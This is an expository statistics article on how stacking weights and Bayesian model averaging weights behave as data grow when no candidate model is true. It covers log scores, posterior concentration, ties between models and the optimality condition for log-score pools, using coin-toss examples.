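# Large-sample theory of stacking weights when no candidate model is true

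## Predictive distributions, the log score and two ways to weight models

Stacking combines the predictions of several statistical models. An analyst fits each model separately, then picks the weights under which a weighted average of the models' predictions would have done best on observations left out of the fits. Bayesian model averaging (BMA), an older method, also takes a weighted average, but it weights each model by the probability, given the data, that the model is the true one. When no model on the list is true, these probabilities are hard to interpret, but some weighted averages still predict better than others. The large-sample theory of stacking covers whether the stacking weights converge in that situation as data accumulate, whether they converge to the best average available, and how fast.

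Suppose there are $K$ candidate models, $M_1,\dots,M_K$, and $n$ observations, $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$. Each model is a family of probability distributions indexed by a parameter $\theta_k$, such as the normal distributions with variance one and unknown mean. In a Bayesian analysis, the model also includes a prior distribution $p(\theta_k\mid M_k)$, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before the data are observed. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give the posterior distribution $p(\theta_k\mid y,M_k)$.

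### Scoring a prediction

The predictive distribution of a model is the probability distribution that the fitted model gives for the next observation, $\tilde y$. The Bayesian version averages over the posterior, so that uncertainty about the parameter carries over into the prediction:

$$p(\tilde y\mid y,M_k)=\int p(\tilde y\mid\theta_k,M_k)\,p(\theta_k\mid y,M_k)\,d\theta_k .$$

A non-Bayesian analyst can plug a single estimate of $\theta_k$ into the model instead. Either works for weighting. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, allow even a purely judgmental forecast, as long as it is a complete probability density and uses only information available before the outcome.

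The log score of a prediction is the logarithm of the density (for discrete outcomes, the probability) that the predictive distribution assigned to the observed outcome. Higher scores are better. With natural logarithms, a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 0.9 scores −0.105 if it rains and −2.303 if it stays dry, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the true chance of rain is 0.5, this forecast scores −1.204 on average, while a forecast of 0.5 would score −0.693.

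The log score is proper, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. It is also local, meaning that it depends on the predictive density only at the observed outcome. Geweke and Amisano cite proofs that, for a variable with more than two possible values, only the log score and its linear transformations have both properties. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, prefer the log score for stacking partly for this reason. Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide objected, in the discussion published with that paper, that hardly anyone outside data compression cares about the log score for its own sake. A Bayesian predictive distribution averages over many parameter values, and it can have a good log score while its mean, the number most users would quote, is a poor forecast. Yao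 and colleagues replied that an analyst with a different goal should stack on a score that matches it. Theorems about the log score therefore concern whole distributions and do not apply to point forecasts without further argument.

Write $p_t$ for the true distribution of the next observation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a prediction $p$ from the truth is the expected log score lost by predicting with $p$ instead of $p_t$:

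$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t,p)=\int p_t(\tilde y)\log p_t(\tilde y)\,d\tilde y-\int p_t(\tilde y)\log p(\tilde y)\,d\tilde y .$$

In the rain example, the KL divergence is 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511. The divergence depends on $p$ only through the expected log score of $p$, so the prediction with the highest expected log score also has the smallest KL divergence. This is useful because an analyst can estimate expected log scores from data without knowing $p_t$. The shortfall of a prediction is the expected log score it loses per observation relative to a stated ideal. When the ideal is the truth, the shortfall is the KL divergence.

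Misspecification is the situation in which the true distribution belongs to none of the candidate models. A wrong model still has, in ordinary cases, one parameter value at which it comes closest to the truth in KL divergence, and statisticians call this value the pseudo-true parameter:

$$\theta_k^*=\arg\min_{\theta_k}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p_t,\;p(\cdot\mid\theta_k,M_k)\big).$$

In an example from Grünwald and de Heide, half of the data points, picked at random, have an input drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and an outcome that is pure standard normal noise. The other half have input and outcome both zero. A linear regression with constant noise variance is misspecified here because half of the points have no noise. Its pseudo-true parameter has every coefficient at zero and a noise variance of 1/2, so the model has the correct mean but the wrong spread. As data accumulate, the posterior of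 a misspecified model typically narrows around the pseudo-true value, and the predictive distribution approaches the closest distribution in the model.

### Two rules for the weights

A pool is a weighted average of the candidates' predictive densities, $\sum_k w_k\,p(\tilde y\mid y,M_k)$, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Those two conditions ensure that the average is itself a probability density. The optimal pool is the one with the highest expected log score under $p_t$. BMA and stacking both produce a pool, and they differ in the weights:

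$$w_k^{\text{BMA}}=\frac{p(M_k)\,p(y\mid M_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^K p(M_j)\,p(y\mid M_j)},\qquad
\hat w^{\text{stack}}=\arg\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k),$$

where the maximisation runs over weights with $w_k\ge 0$ and $\sum_k w_k=1$, a set that mathematicians call the simplex.

The BMA weight is the posterior probability of the model. It multiplies the prior probability $p(M_k)$ by the marginal likelihood, $p(y\mid M_k)=\int p(y\mid\theta_k,M_k)\,p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\,d\theta_k$, which is the density that the model gave to the whole data set before any of it arrived, and then normalises. The marginal likelihood factors into a chain of one-step-ahead predictions, so that

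$$\log p(y\mid M_k)=\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(y_i\mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},M_k).$$

It is thus the model's total log score when each observation is predicted from the earlier ones.

Stacking uses leave-one-out prediction instead. The symbol $y_{-i}$ stands for all the data except $y_i$, and $p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_k)$ is the density that model $k$, fitted to those other $n-1$ observations, gives to $y_i$. If each model predicted data already used to fit it, flexible models would look better than they are. After choosing the weights, the analyst uses the fits to the full data to predict new observations. Exact leave-one-out prediction requires refitting every model $n$ times. Yao and colleagues avoid this by reweighting simulation draws from a single fit and smoothing the largest of these importance weights. Stacking fits the models first and the weights afterwards, whereas a one-step combination, such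 as a mixture model, fits both jointly. Yao (2019), in *Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that joint fitting usually requires much more computation and can be unstable in small samples.

BMA sums each model's log scores separately and then exponentiates the totals. Under equal prior probabilities, a lead of 10 in the total gives one model about 22,000 times the weight of the other, and because the totals grow with $n$, nearly all the weight usually ends up on one model. Stacking averages the models' densities before taking the logarithm, so a model with a poor total can still receive substantial weight if it predicts well on the observations where the others fail. Adding an exact copy of a candidate leaves the stacked prediction unchanged, because the copy adds nothing to the set of possible pools, but under BMA with equal prior probabilities it doubles the copied model's prior share relative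 to every other model.

BMA weights also depend heavily on the prior inside each model. In an example of Yao's, the data lie close to zero and the model is normal with variance one and an unknown mean, which has a normal prior centered at zero with standard deviation 10. Raising that standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the fitted model's predictions, but it divides the marginal likelihood by about 10. The marginal likelihood is a product of one-step-ahead predictive densities, and almost all of the drop comes from the first, which depends on the prior alone and falls from about 0.040 to 0.004 near zero. Stacking weights barely change because every leave-one-out prediction uses $n-1$ observations. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that the sensitivity of BMA weights to the prior does not vanish as the sample grows. In Yao's example the factor of about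 ten remains at every $n$, although a gap between models that widens with each observation will eventually outweigh it.

The two kinds of weight also mean different things. A posterior model probability is the probability that $M_k$ is true, assuming that one of the candidates is. Meng Li, another discussant of Yao and colleagues, thought this assumption arguably always flawed but granted that the weights may still be useful in practice. Steel is more comfortable with them and interprets the prior over models as expressing which models would be useful proxies for the process behind the data. Clyde and Iversen (2013), in *Bayesian Model Averaging in the M-Open Framework*, drop the idea of a true candidate and treat the models as part of the action space, the set of things a decision-maker can choose. On that view, the choice of a weight affects prediction but implies nothing about whether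 the model is true.

Yao connects the two readings. Suppose the analyst believes that one candidate is true and calculates the expected log score of each pool under the BMA prediction. Because the log score is proper, the weights that maximise this expectation are exactly the posterior model probabilities. Stacking replaces the expectation with an average over the observed data, so the two methods differ in how they estimate a pool's future performance.

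### How the two rules arose

Averaging forecasts is much older than either rule. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace it back at least to Francis Galton, who observed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. Mervyn Stone coined the term "opinion pool" in 1961 for a combination of several people's probability distributions, and Edward Leamer described BMA in 1978. David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992, and Leo Breiman studied how constraints on the weights affect it in 1996. Most of this early work combined point predictions and judged them by squared error. Smyth and Wolpert extended stacking to probability densities in 1998. In econometrics, Hall and Mitchell proposed in 2007 to choose the weights of a density pool by maximising its past log score, and Geweke and Amisano, in a working paper published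 as a journal article in 2011, derived many properties of the resulting pools. Their data are time series, so they predict each observation only from earlier ones. Clyde and Iversen gave stacking a Bayesian decision-theoretic basis in 2013, and Yao and colleagues combined posterior predictive distributions, the log score and fast leave-one-out calculation in 2018 to produce the rule written above.

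### What it means that no candidate is true

José Bernardo and Adrian Smith, in a 1994 textbook, sorted modelling problems into three classes, and the stacking literature has kept their labels. Yao and colleagues give the definitions roughly as follows:

- M-closed: the true model is on the list, although the analyst does not know which one it is.
- M-complete: a true model exists but is not on the list, and the analyst uses the listed models anyway because they are easier to compute with or to explain.
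- M-open: the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, because the task is too difficult or because time or expertise is lacking.

Authors agree about M-closed but disagree about where M-complete ends and M-open begins. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, read Bernardo and Smith as saying that a true model exists in M-open problems but that nobody can specify it. They prefer a stronger definition, under which nobody can conceive of a true model, because it keeps the classes from overlapping. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, had already used the stronger version and credited it to Bernardo and Smith. Their example is the collected works of Shakespeare as a sequence of letters. Shakespeare generated the data, but a probability model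 of how he did so makes no sense, even if one might guess the next letter better than chance. Bertrand Clarke, who co-wrote both papers, took a middle position in the 2018 discussion, holding that the original definition permits problems without a true model but lets the classes overlap. Steel uses only two classes and calls a problem M-open whenever the list omits the true model.

This dispute is partly about words, but it has a mathematical consequence. A limit theorem about weights states that a random quantity approaches a target as $n$ grows, for example with probability tending to one or with average squared error tending to zero. Both "probability" and "average" refer to the distribution that generates the data. The target depends on that distribution too, since the optimal pool is optimal in expected log score under $p_t$. Without $p_t$, neither the target nor the mode of convergence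 is defined. Le and Clarke prove, for M-complete problems, that the leave-one-out average loss approaches the expected loss on a new observation. They decline to extend the result to M-open problems because the mode of convergence is undefined there. Yao and colleagues concede in their rejoinder that the limit is unclear if no true data-generating mechanism exists. They add that real data always contain trends nobody has modelled, so any asymptotic result is provisional.

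An analyst can still compute stacking weights in such a case, since the formula requires only the data and the candidates' densities. But in a record of one head, ten tails, a hundred heads, a thousand tails and so on, the running share of heads keeps swinging between about 9% and 91%, so weights that suit the record at one stage do not suit it at the next.

In the theorems on stacking, misspecification therefore means that a true distribution exists but no candidate model contains it. Geweke and Amisano explicitly assume a data-generating process that need not be among the models, and they require average log scores along the series to converge to a limit. Because $p_t$ must exist but need not be known, such theorems can apply to M-complete problems and to M-open problems as Yao and colleagues define them. For M-open problems in Le and Clarke's sense, they are at most a heuristic guide.

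### A coin and two wrong models

The simplest case of misspecification has two candidate models with no parameters to estimate. A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, independently on each toss. The low model gives heads a probability of 0.2, and the high model gives it 0.8. Both are wrong, and more data cannot improve either of them.

If $n$ tosses produce $h$ heads, the marginal likelihood is $0.2^h\,0.8^{\,n-h}$ for the low model and $0.8^h\,0.2^{\,n-h}$ for the high model. BMA multiplies each by its prior probability, say one half, and normalises. For stacking, let $w$ be the weight on the high model. The pool then gives heads a probability of $0.2+0.6w$, which can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, and the stacking weight is the $w$ between 0 and 1 that maximises

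$$\frac hn\log(0.2+0.6w)+\Big(1-\frac hn\Big)\log(0.8-0.6w).$$

Leaving out a toss makes no difference here, because each model is fixed and predicts the same thing whatever the other tosses showed, and neither model contains a prior. The example therefore shows how the weights behave when there are no errors in estimating parameters, and only richer examples can show how the two interact. Replacing the observed share $h/n$ with the true probability 0.6 turns the formula into the pool's expected log score, and the optimal pool uses the weight that maximises it.

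## When Bayesian model weights concentrate on one model

The log posterior odds of two models, meaning the log ratio of their BMA weights, equal the difference between the models' total one-step-ahead log scores plus their log prior odds. If the log posterior odds grow without bound in either direction, one of the two models loses all its weight. In large samples, they are a sum of terms that grow with $n$ at different rates, and the fastest-growing nonzero term determines how the weight is divided between the models.

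### The log posterior odds in large samples

Take two models with $d_1$ and $d_2$ free parameters, and independent observations from $p_t$. Write $\ell_k(\theta)=\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid\theta,M_k)$ for the log-likelihood of model $k$. The marginal likelihood is the integral of $e^{\ell_k(\theta)}$ against the prior. With many observations, the integrand has a sharp peak at the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta_k$, the parameter value with the highest log-likelihood. Near the peak the log-likelihood is almost quadratic,

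$$\ell_k(\theta)\approx\ell_k(\hat\theta_k)-\frac n2(\theta-\hat\theta_k)^{\top}J_k(\theta-\hat\theta_k),$$

where the matrix $J_k$ measures its curvature per observation. The prior density barely changes across so narrow a peak, so its value there can stand in for the whole function. What remains is a Gaussian integral, and its solution is the Laplace approximation:

$$\log p(y\mid M_k)\approx\ell_k(\hat\theta_k)-\frac{d_k}2\log n+\frac{d_k}2\log 2\pi-\frac12\log|J_k|+\log p(\hat\theta_k\mid M_k).$$

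The $\log n$ penalty arises because the peak has width of order $1/\sqrt n$ in each of $d_k$ directions, so the share of the prior under the peak shrinks like $n^{-d_k/2}$.

*Nonasymptotic Laplace approximation under model misspecification* (2020) and *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) both derive this penalty without assuming a true model. The 2010 result also includes a term that compares the curvature of the log-likelihood with the variance of its slope, which the 2020 result lacks. This disagreement matters little in large samples, because the term stays bounded while others grow.

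The estimate $\hat\theta_k$ lies within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of the pseudo-true parameter $\theta_k^*$, so replacing one by the other changes the log-likelihood only by a bounded amount. After the replacement, each observation contributes

$$r_i=\log p(y_i\mid\theta_1^*,M_1)-\log p(y_i\mid\theta_2^*,M_2)$$

to the gap between the models. These contributions are independent. Their mean, $\Delta$, is the KL divergence of the second model's closest distribution minus that of the first's, and their standard deviation is $\sigma$. By the central limit theorem their sum is $n\Delta+\sigma\sqrt n\,Z_n$, where $Z_n$ is approximately standard normal. Hence

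$$\log\frac{p(M_1\mid y)}{p(M_2\mid y)}=n\Delta+\sigma\sqrt n\,Z_n+\frac{d_2-d_1}2\log n+O_p(1).$$

The $O_p(1)$ term is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability and contains the prior odds, the prior densities and the curvatures. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, use the same expansion and describe it as well known under standard regularity conditions.

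Suppose that $\Delta=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$, and that the second model has one extra parameter. At $n=100$ the KL term is 1, the random term is typically about 10 in either direction, and the penalty is 2.3. At $n=10{,}000$ the KL term and the random term are both about 100, and the penalty is 4.6. The KL term does not clearly exceed the random term until $n=1{,}000{,}000$, when the KL term is 10,000 and the random term is about 1,000. All these numbers are in nats (units of natural logarithms), and a lead of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

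### One model closer than the rest

If $\Delta$ is positive, the term $n\Delta$ eventually exceeds all the others. The weight on the second model then falls exponentially, with $-\frac1n\log w_2\to\Delta$. The same holds for every other model on a finite list, so the weight of the closest candidate tends to one even though that candidate is wrong. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) gives the corresponding rate for parameter values within a single model.

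The gap $\Delta$ appears in an exponent, so narrowing it has a large effect. Rossell and Rubio (2021), in *Additive Bayesian Variable Selection Under Censoring and Misspecification*, studied which variables Bayesian weights retain in models of survival times, where some patients leave a study before the event of interest. Both this censoring and assuming the wrong form for a variable's effect exponentially reduced the power to detect real effects.

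The formula is exact for the coin with two wrong models, since neither model has a parameter to estimate. Each head adds $\log 4=1.386$ to the log odds for the high model and each tail subtracts the same amount, so the log odds are $\log 4$ times the lead of heads over tails. When the true probability of heads is 0.6, the high model has a KL divergence of 0.105 from the truth and the low model has one of 0.382, so the log odds grow by 0.277 nats per toss on average. After 100 tosses the expected lead is 20 heads, which gives odds of about a trillion to one.

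Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analysed the same pair of models and found a probability of about 0.1 that the high model still has no lead after 50 tosses. If the high model were true, the probability would be less than 0.0001. Misspecification therefore slows concentration here but does not prevent it.

### Two equally close models

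When two models are equally far from the truth but have different closest distributions, $\Delta$ is zero and $\sigma$ is not, so the random term of order $\sqrt n$ outgrows both the dimension penalty and the prior odds. The log odds are then typically far from zero, and their sign is random. Huggins and Miller prove that the weight on either model converges in distribution to a variable that equals 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. For models without free parameters, their theorem requires independent observations, a positive and finite variance of $r_i$, and a bounded sixth moment. They extend it to models with parameters when the expansion above holds and the posteriors concentrate around the pseudo-true values.

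When two models tie, BMA does not approach equal weights as data accumulate, although equal weights often make a good pool. With three or more tied models, one still gets nearly all the weight, and each model's chance of being that one depends on how the models' log scores vary together. Suppose three tied models have equally variable scores, but two of them have almost identical scores on every observation while the third's scores vary independently. The third model then gets nearly all the weight about half the time, rather than one time in three.

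Convergence in distribution describes how the weight varies across many separate data sets of the same size. When an analyst keeps adding data to a single set, the log odds behave like a random walk without drift, which changes sign infinitely often, so the weight keeps moving from near 0 to near 1 and back. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior of a wrong model concentrates on a set of parameter values that may contain more than one point, and used an example to show that it need not converge to any distribution over that set. As Gelman and Shalizi put it, the posterior can alternate between the closest points forever. The reversals become rarer as $n$ grows, so at almost any one sample size the analyst would see a decisive weight and no sign of a tie.

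A fair coin shows how quickly this happens. The low and high models are equally wrong about it, and the average lead of one side after 100 tosses is about 8. A lead of 8 heads, or 54 heads and 46 tails, gives odds of $4^8$, or about 65,000 to 1, for the high model. Unless the tosses split exactly evenly, the odds after 100 tosses are at least 16 to 1 for one of the models. The probability of an exact split is 8% after 100 tosses and 0.8% after 10,000. A lead of five tosses is enough to cancel prior odds of 1,000 to 1.

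Near ties are more common in practice than exact ties, so Huggins and Miller let the gap $\Delta$ between the models shrink as the sample grows, keeping $n\Delta$ comparable to $\sigma\sqrt n$. Let $\eta=\sqrt n\,\Delta/\sigma$. In the limit, the model closer to the truth receives all the weight with probability $\Phi(\eta)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and otherwise the other model receives it. At $\eta=2$, the model farther from the truth receives almost all the weight in about one data set in 50. The coin with a true probability of 0.6 reaches $\eta=2$ after 96 tosses, and the pair with $\Delta=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$ needs 40,000 observations.

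The random term is large when the candidates differ greatly from one another. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) derive this for linear regression in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* and also document overconfident weights in published applications.

### Nested models with the same closest distribution

If one model contains another and its extra parameters bring it no closer to the truth, both models have the same closest distribution to the truth. Then $r_i$ is zero for every observation, so $\Delta$ and $\sigma$ are also zero. The largest remaining term is the dimension penalty, which favours the smaller model, and the weight on the larger model falls in proportion to $n^{-(d_2-d_1)/2}$. This polynomial rate is far slower than the exponential rate at which the weight falls on a model that is farther from the truth.

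Suppose that the data come from a uniform distribution with mean zero and variance one. The smaller model is the standard normal distribution. The larger is the normal distribution with variance one and an unknown mean, which has a standard normal prior. Both are wrong, and the standard normal is the closest distribution in each. The exact odds for the smaller model are

$$\sqrt{n+1}\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n^2\bar y^2}{2(n+1)}\Big),$$

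where $\bar y$ is the sample mean. If $\bar y$ lies at its typical distance of $1/\sqrt n$ from zero, the odds are about 6 to 1 at $n=100$ and 61 to 1 at $n=10{,}000$. A hundred times more data increase them only tenfold.

*Concentration of Posterior Probabilities and Normalized L0 Criteria in Regression* (Rossell, 2018) gives both the exponential and the polynomial rate for a fixed list of models. Rossell and Rubio find that misspecification does not change the large-sample rate at which superfluous variables lose weight. Slow concentration matters little in this case, because once the extra parameters are well estimated, the models with and without them make almost the same predictions, and the division of weight between the two models hardly affects the log score.

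### What the results assume

These calculations apply to a fixed, finite list of candidates, each with a positive prior probability. Each model must have a fixed number of parameters, a single pseudo-true value, a smooth log-likelihood with positive curvature there, and a prior density that is positive nearby. The observations are independent draws from one distribution. Each model's posterior must also concentrate around its pseudo-true parameter, since otherwise parameter values elsewhere would contribute substantially to the integral.

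Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates near the distributions closest to the truth in KL divergence. Their conditions include a limit on the size of the model and enough prior probability near those distributions. For models with finitely many parameters, they showed in 2012 that the posterior becomes approximately normal and centres on the pseudo-true value. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews this result and its main drawback, which is that the width of the posterior no longer matches how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. A 95% posterior interval may therefore not cover the pseudo-true value 95% of the time. This mismatch does not change the terms of the log posterior odds that grow with the sample size.

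### Long lists and very large models

If the list of candidate models is fixed, the weight of each inferior model vanishes as the sample size $n$ grows, so the sum of these weights vanishes too. The sum need not vanish if the list grows with $n$. For example, a regression with $p$ potential explanatory variables has $2^p$ candidate models. Under equal prior odds, each model with one superfluous variable has a weight of order $1/\sqrt n$ relative to the best model, and there are nearly $p$ such models. Their combined weight vanishes only if $p$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$.

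Rossell describes three remedies: spreading the prior on each coefficient more widely, giving larger models a lower prior probability, and using priors whose density is zero where a coefficient is zero. Under a prior that gives every model size the same total probability, $p$ can grow like a power of $n$ if the best model stays small. Stronger penalties let $p$ grow faster, but they also remove variables that matter. In Rossell's simulations, with 5 to 20 relevant variables, the strongest penalties substantially reduced power. Rossell proves that when the weights do concentrate, the chance of choosing the wrong model is at most twice the expected weight outside the best one. This bound still holds in near ties, where the expected weight on the inferior model is large.

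Models that are clearly farther from the truth can also overtake the closest model if there are enough of them. Suppose that $K$ rivals all trail the closest model by $\Delta$ per observation, and that their random terms are roughly independent. The largest of $K$ standard normal variables is about $\sqrt{2\log K}$, so the largest random gain among the rivals is about $\sigma\sqrt{2n\log K}$. A rival therefore overtakes the closest model if $\log K$ exceeds $n\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\Delta=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, about 150 rivals are enough.

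In infinite-dimensional models, new rival distributions may keep appearing as the sample grows. Peter Grünwald and John Langford proved in 2007 that Bayesian inference can then fail permanently in a classification problem. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that at every sample size some bad distribution happens to fit well, so the posterior always puts most of its mass on a bad distribution, although not always the same one.

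Grünwald and van Ommen looked for the same failure in ordinary linear regression, using the data described earlier in which half of the points have no noise. Their candidates were nested regressions of increasing size. The smallest already contained the closest distribution, yet the posterior moved towards ever larger models as the sample grew. In the polynomial version, with degrees up to 50 and 100 observations, the fitted curve was far from the true flat line. Standard Bayesian inference worked very well when they made the noise constant, which suggests that misspecification was the cause. Simulations cannot show that the failure lasts forever, and in a variant with a single regression of high but finite dimension, the posterior eventually recovered, at a much larger sample size than a correct model would need.

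The failure was in point predictions, measured by squared error, while the log score stayed good. Grünwald and van Ommen explain the discrepancy with a 1998 result of Andrew Barron, which does not require a correct model. It bounds how far the total expected log score of sequential Bayesian prediction can fall below that of the closest distribution. The bound depends on the prior and usually grows only like $\log n$. In their simulation, the Bayesian prediction even had a higher total log score than the closest single distribution up to about 100 observations. This was possible because it mixed many distributions, and a mixture can be closer to the truth than any of its components.

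That advantage disappears once the weights concentrate. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the Bernoulli coin model avoids this problem if the analyst admits every probability between 0.2 and 0.8, but that in general a model must contain all mixtures of its own densities to avoid it. For normal regressions, this would mean allowing any mixture of normal distributions for the noise, which they consider impractical. Other proposals change Bayesian updating itself, for instance by giving the likelihood less influence or, as Huggins and Miller suggest, by averaging the weights over resampled data sets.

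### The cost of concentration for the coin

BMA starts with equal weights and predicts heads with probability 0.5. If the true probability is 0.6, the expected log score of this prediction is 0.020 nats per toss below that of the true distribution. As heads outnumber tails by a growing margin, the prediction moves past 0.6 towards 0.8.

| Heads minus tails | Odds for the high model | Weight on the high model | BMA probability of heads | Shortfall against the truth (nats) |
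|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 to 16 | 0.059 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 0.996 | 0.798 | 0.102 |
| Limit | Unbounded | 1 | 0.800 | 0.105 |

A lead of one head over tails improves the prediction slightly, but each further head in the lead makes it worse. The expected lead is already two heads after ten tosses. With unlimited data the shortfall settles at 0.105, about five times what it was before the first toss. Averaged over the results of ten tosses, it is slightly higher, at 0.115, because the low model leads in about one sequence in six. With a suitable fixed weight, the mixture of the two models would predict 0.6 exactly and have no shortfall.

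For a fair coin the loss is larger, about 0.223 nats per toss, because equal weights give the correct probability of heads, 0.5, while BMA's prediction ends up near 0.2 or 0.8.

### The case for concentration

BMA weights indicate which candidate is closest to the truth, and they do so correctly and quickly when there are few candidates and one is clearly closer than the rest. An analyst may need a single model, either to explain a mechanism or because running several takes too many resources. A weight near one is useful for choosing that model. A pool might predict better, but that would not show which model to choose.

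The value of knowing which model is closest depends on what "closest" means for the problem. Jewson points out that KL divergence is sensitive to a model's tails, since an observation to which the model gives almost no density has an enormous effect on the log score. Removing one outlier can therefore change the result considerably. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about economic models fitted by minimising a distance between the model and the data. The best-fitting parameter of a wrong model is the right basis for a decision only under special prior beliefs, and small changes to those beliefs overturn the result. A weight near one also doesn't show whether the closest candidate is a good model. In the coin example, the high model receives all the weight despite its error of 0.2. Gelman and Shalizi therefore recommend testing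 a model's implications against the data instead of comparing the model with a rival.

BMA is also optimal for prediction if the truth is one of the candidates, picked with the prior probabilities, and its parameters come from the prior. The BMA prediction is then the exact distribution of the next observation given the data, so no other prediction based on the same data has a higher expected log score. If the coin's true probability is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, a forecaster who keeps the weights equal loses 0.193 nats per toss on average, while the expected total loss of BMA never exceeds $\log 2=0.693$ nats. This optimality holds on average over the truths that the prior allows, which do not include a true probability of 0.6.

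A weaker guarantee survives when every candidate is wrong. The density that BMA gives to the whole data set is $\sum_k p(M_k)\,p(y\mid M_k)$, which is at least as large as any single term of the sum. Taking logarithms gives, for every model $k$,

$$\log p_{\text{BMA}}(y)\ \ge\ \log p(y\mid M_k)-\log\frac1{p(M_k)}.$$

With two models and equal prior probabilities, the total log score of BMA is thus at most 0.693 nats below that of the better candidate, whatever the data. This guarantee applies only to comparisons with single candidates. Over 1,000 tosses of the coin whose true probability of heads is 0.6, BMA scores within 0.693 nats of the high model, but on average both score about 105 nats below a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.6.

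## What the best combination is, and when it uses more than one model

To find the weights with which the two coin models, or any other candidates, predict best, suppose that an analyst knows the true distribution $p_t$ and has no parameters left to estimate. Each candidate then has a fixed density $p_k(y)$, which for a model with parameters is the density at the pseudo-true parameter. Weights $w$ turn these densities into the pool $p_w(y)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)$, whose expected log score is

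$$G(w)=E\,\log\sum_{k=1}^K w_k\,p_k(Y).$$

The expectation is over outcomes $Y$ drawn from $p_t$. The optimal pool maximises $G$, and estimating its weights from data is a separate problem.

### A function with one peak

At any single outcome, the pooled density is a straight-line function of the weights. The logarithm is concave and averaging preserves concavity, so $G$ is concave too: it has no separate local peaks. For two models with weight $w$ on the first, the second derivative is

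$$G''(w)=-E\left[\left(\frac{p_1(Y)-p_2(Y)}{w\,p_1(Y)+(1-w)\,p_2(Y)}\right)^2\right],$$

which is negative unless the two densities agree on every outcome that can occur. Geweke and Amisano derive the same formula for the average score on observed data. It makes the optimisation easy, and they needed 0.22 seconds to find the best weights for six models on 7,324 daily stock returns.

A finite list of candidates always has a best pool, because the simplex of weights is closed and bounded, but an infinite list can lack one. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that for an infinite list, the distribution closest to the truth typically lies outside the set of finite mixtures, and that its density may integrate to less than one.

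### The optimality condition

Let $p^*$ be the optimal pool, and move a small share $t$ of the total weight to model $k$. The new pool is $(1-t)\,p^*+t\,p_k$, and the expected log score changes by

$$E\,\log\left(1+t\left(\frac{p_k(Y)}{p^*(Y)}-1\right)\right).$$

The slope of this expression at $t=0$ is $E[p_k(Y)/p^*(Y)]-1$. It cannot be positive, since otherwise a small move would improve on the optimum. Therefore

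$$E\left[\frac{p_k(Y)}{p^*(Y)}\right]\le 1\quad\text{for every model }k,$$

with equality for every model that has positive weight. The equality holds because the average of these expected ratios, with the optimal weights, is $E[p^*(Y)/p^*(Y)]=1$. Numbers that never exceed 1 can average 1 only if each one that counts towards the average equals 1.

The condition also suffices for optimality. If it holds for $p^*$, then every other pool $q$ also has $E[q(Y)/p^*(Y)]\le 1$. Jensen's inequality then gives $E\log(q(Y)/p^*(Y))\le \log E[q(Y)/p^*(Y)]\le 0$, so no pool has a higher expected log score than $p^*$. *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2024) proves the same equivalence for e-variables, which measure evidence against a statistical hypothesis. The word "numeraire" comes from finance, where the condition was used earlier.

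The optimal pool is a log-optimal portfolio. Suppose an investor divides capital among $K$ stocks in proportions $w$ and restores those proportions every period. If stock $k$ multiplies the money placed in it by $X_k$, the portfolio multiplies the capital by $\sum_k w_kX_k$, and its long-run growth rate is the expected logarithm of that factor. Setting $X_k=p_k(Y)$ makes this growth rate equal to $G(w)$. Algoet and Cover (1988), in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment*, state the optimality condition for stocks and credit it to a 1980 paper by Robert Bell and Thomas Cover. Leo Breiman, who later studied the constraints on stacking weights, showed in 1961 that the log-optimal portfolio is the best long-run choice when returns are independent from period to period.

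The condition limits the chance that any other pool $q$ with fixed weights will outscore the optimal pool by a wide margin. If the observations are independent, the product of the ratios $q(y_i)/p^*(y_i)$ has an expectation of at most 1 at every sample size. By Markov's inequality, the product is then at least $c$ with probability at most $1/c$. The chance that $q$ leads the optimal pool by 5 nats or more in total log score is therefore at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, for any number of observations.

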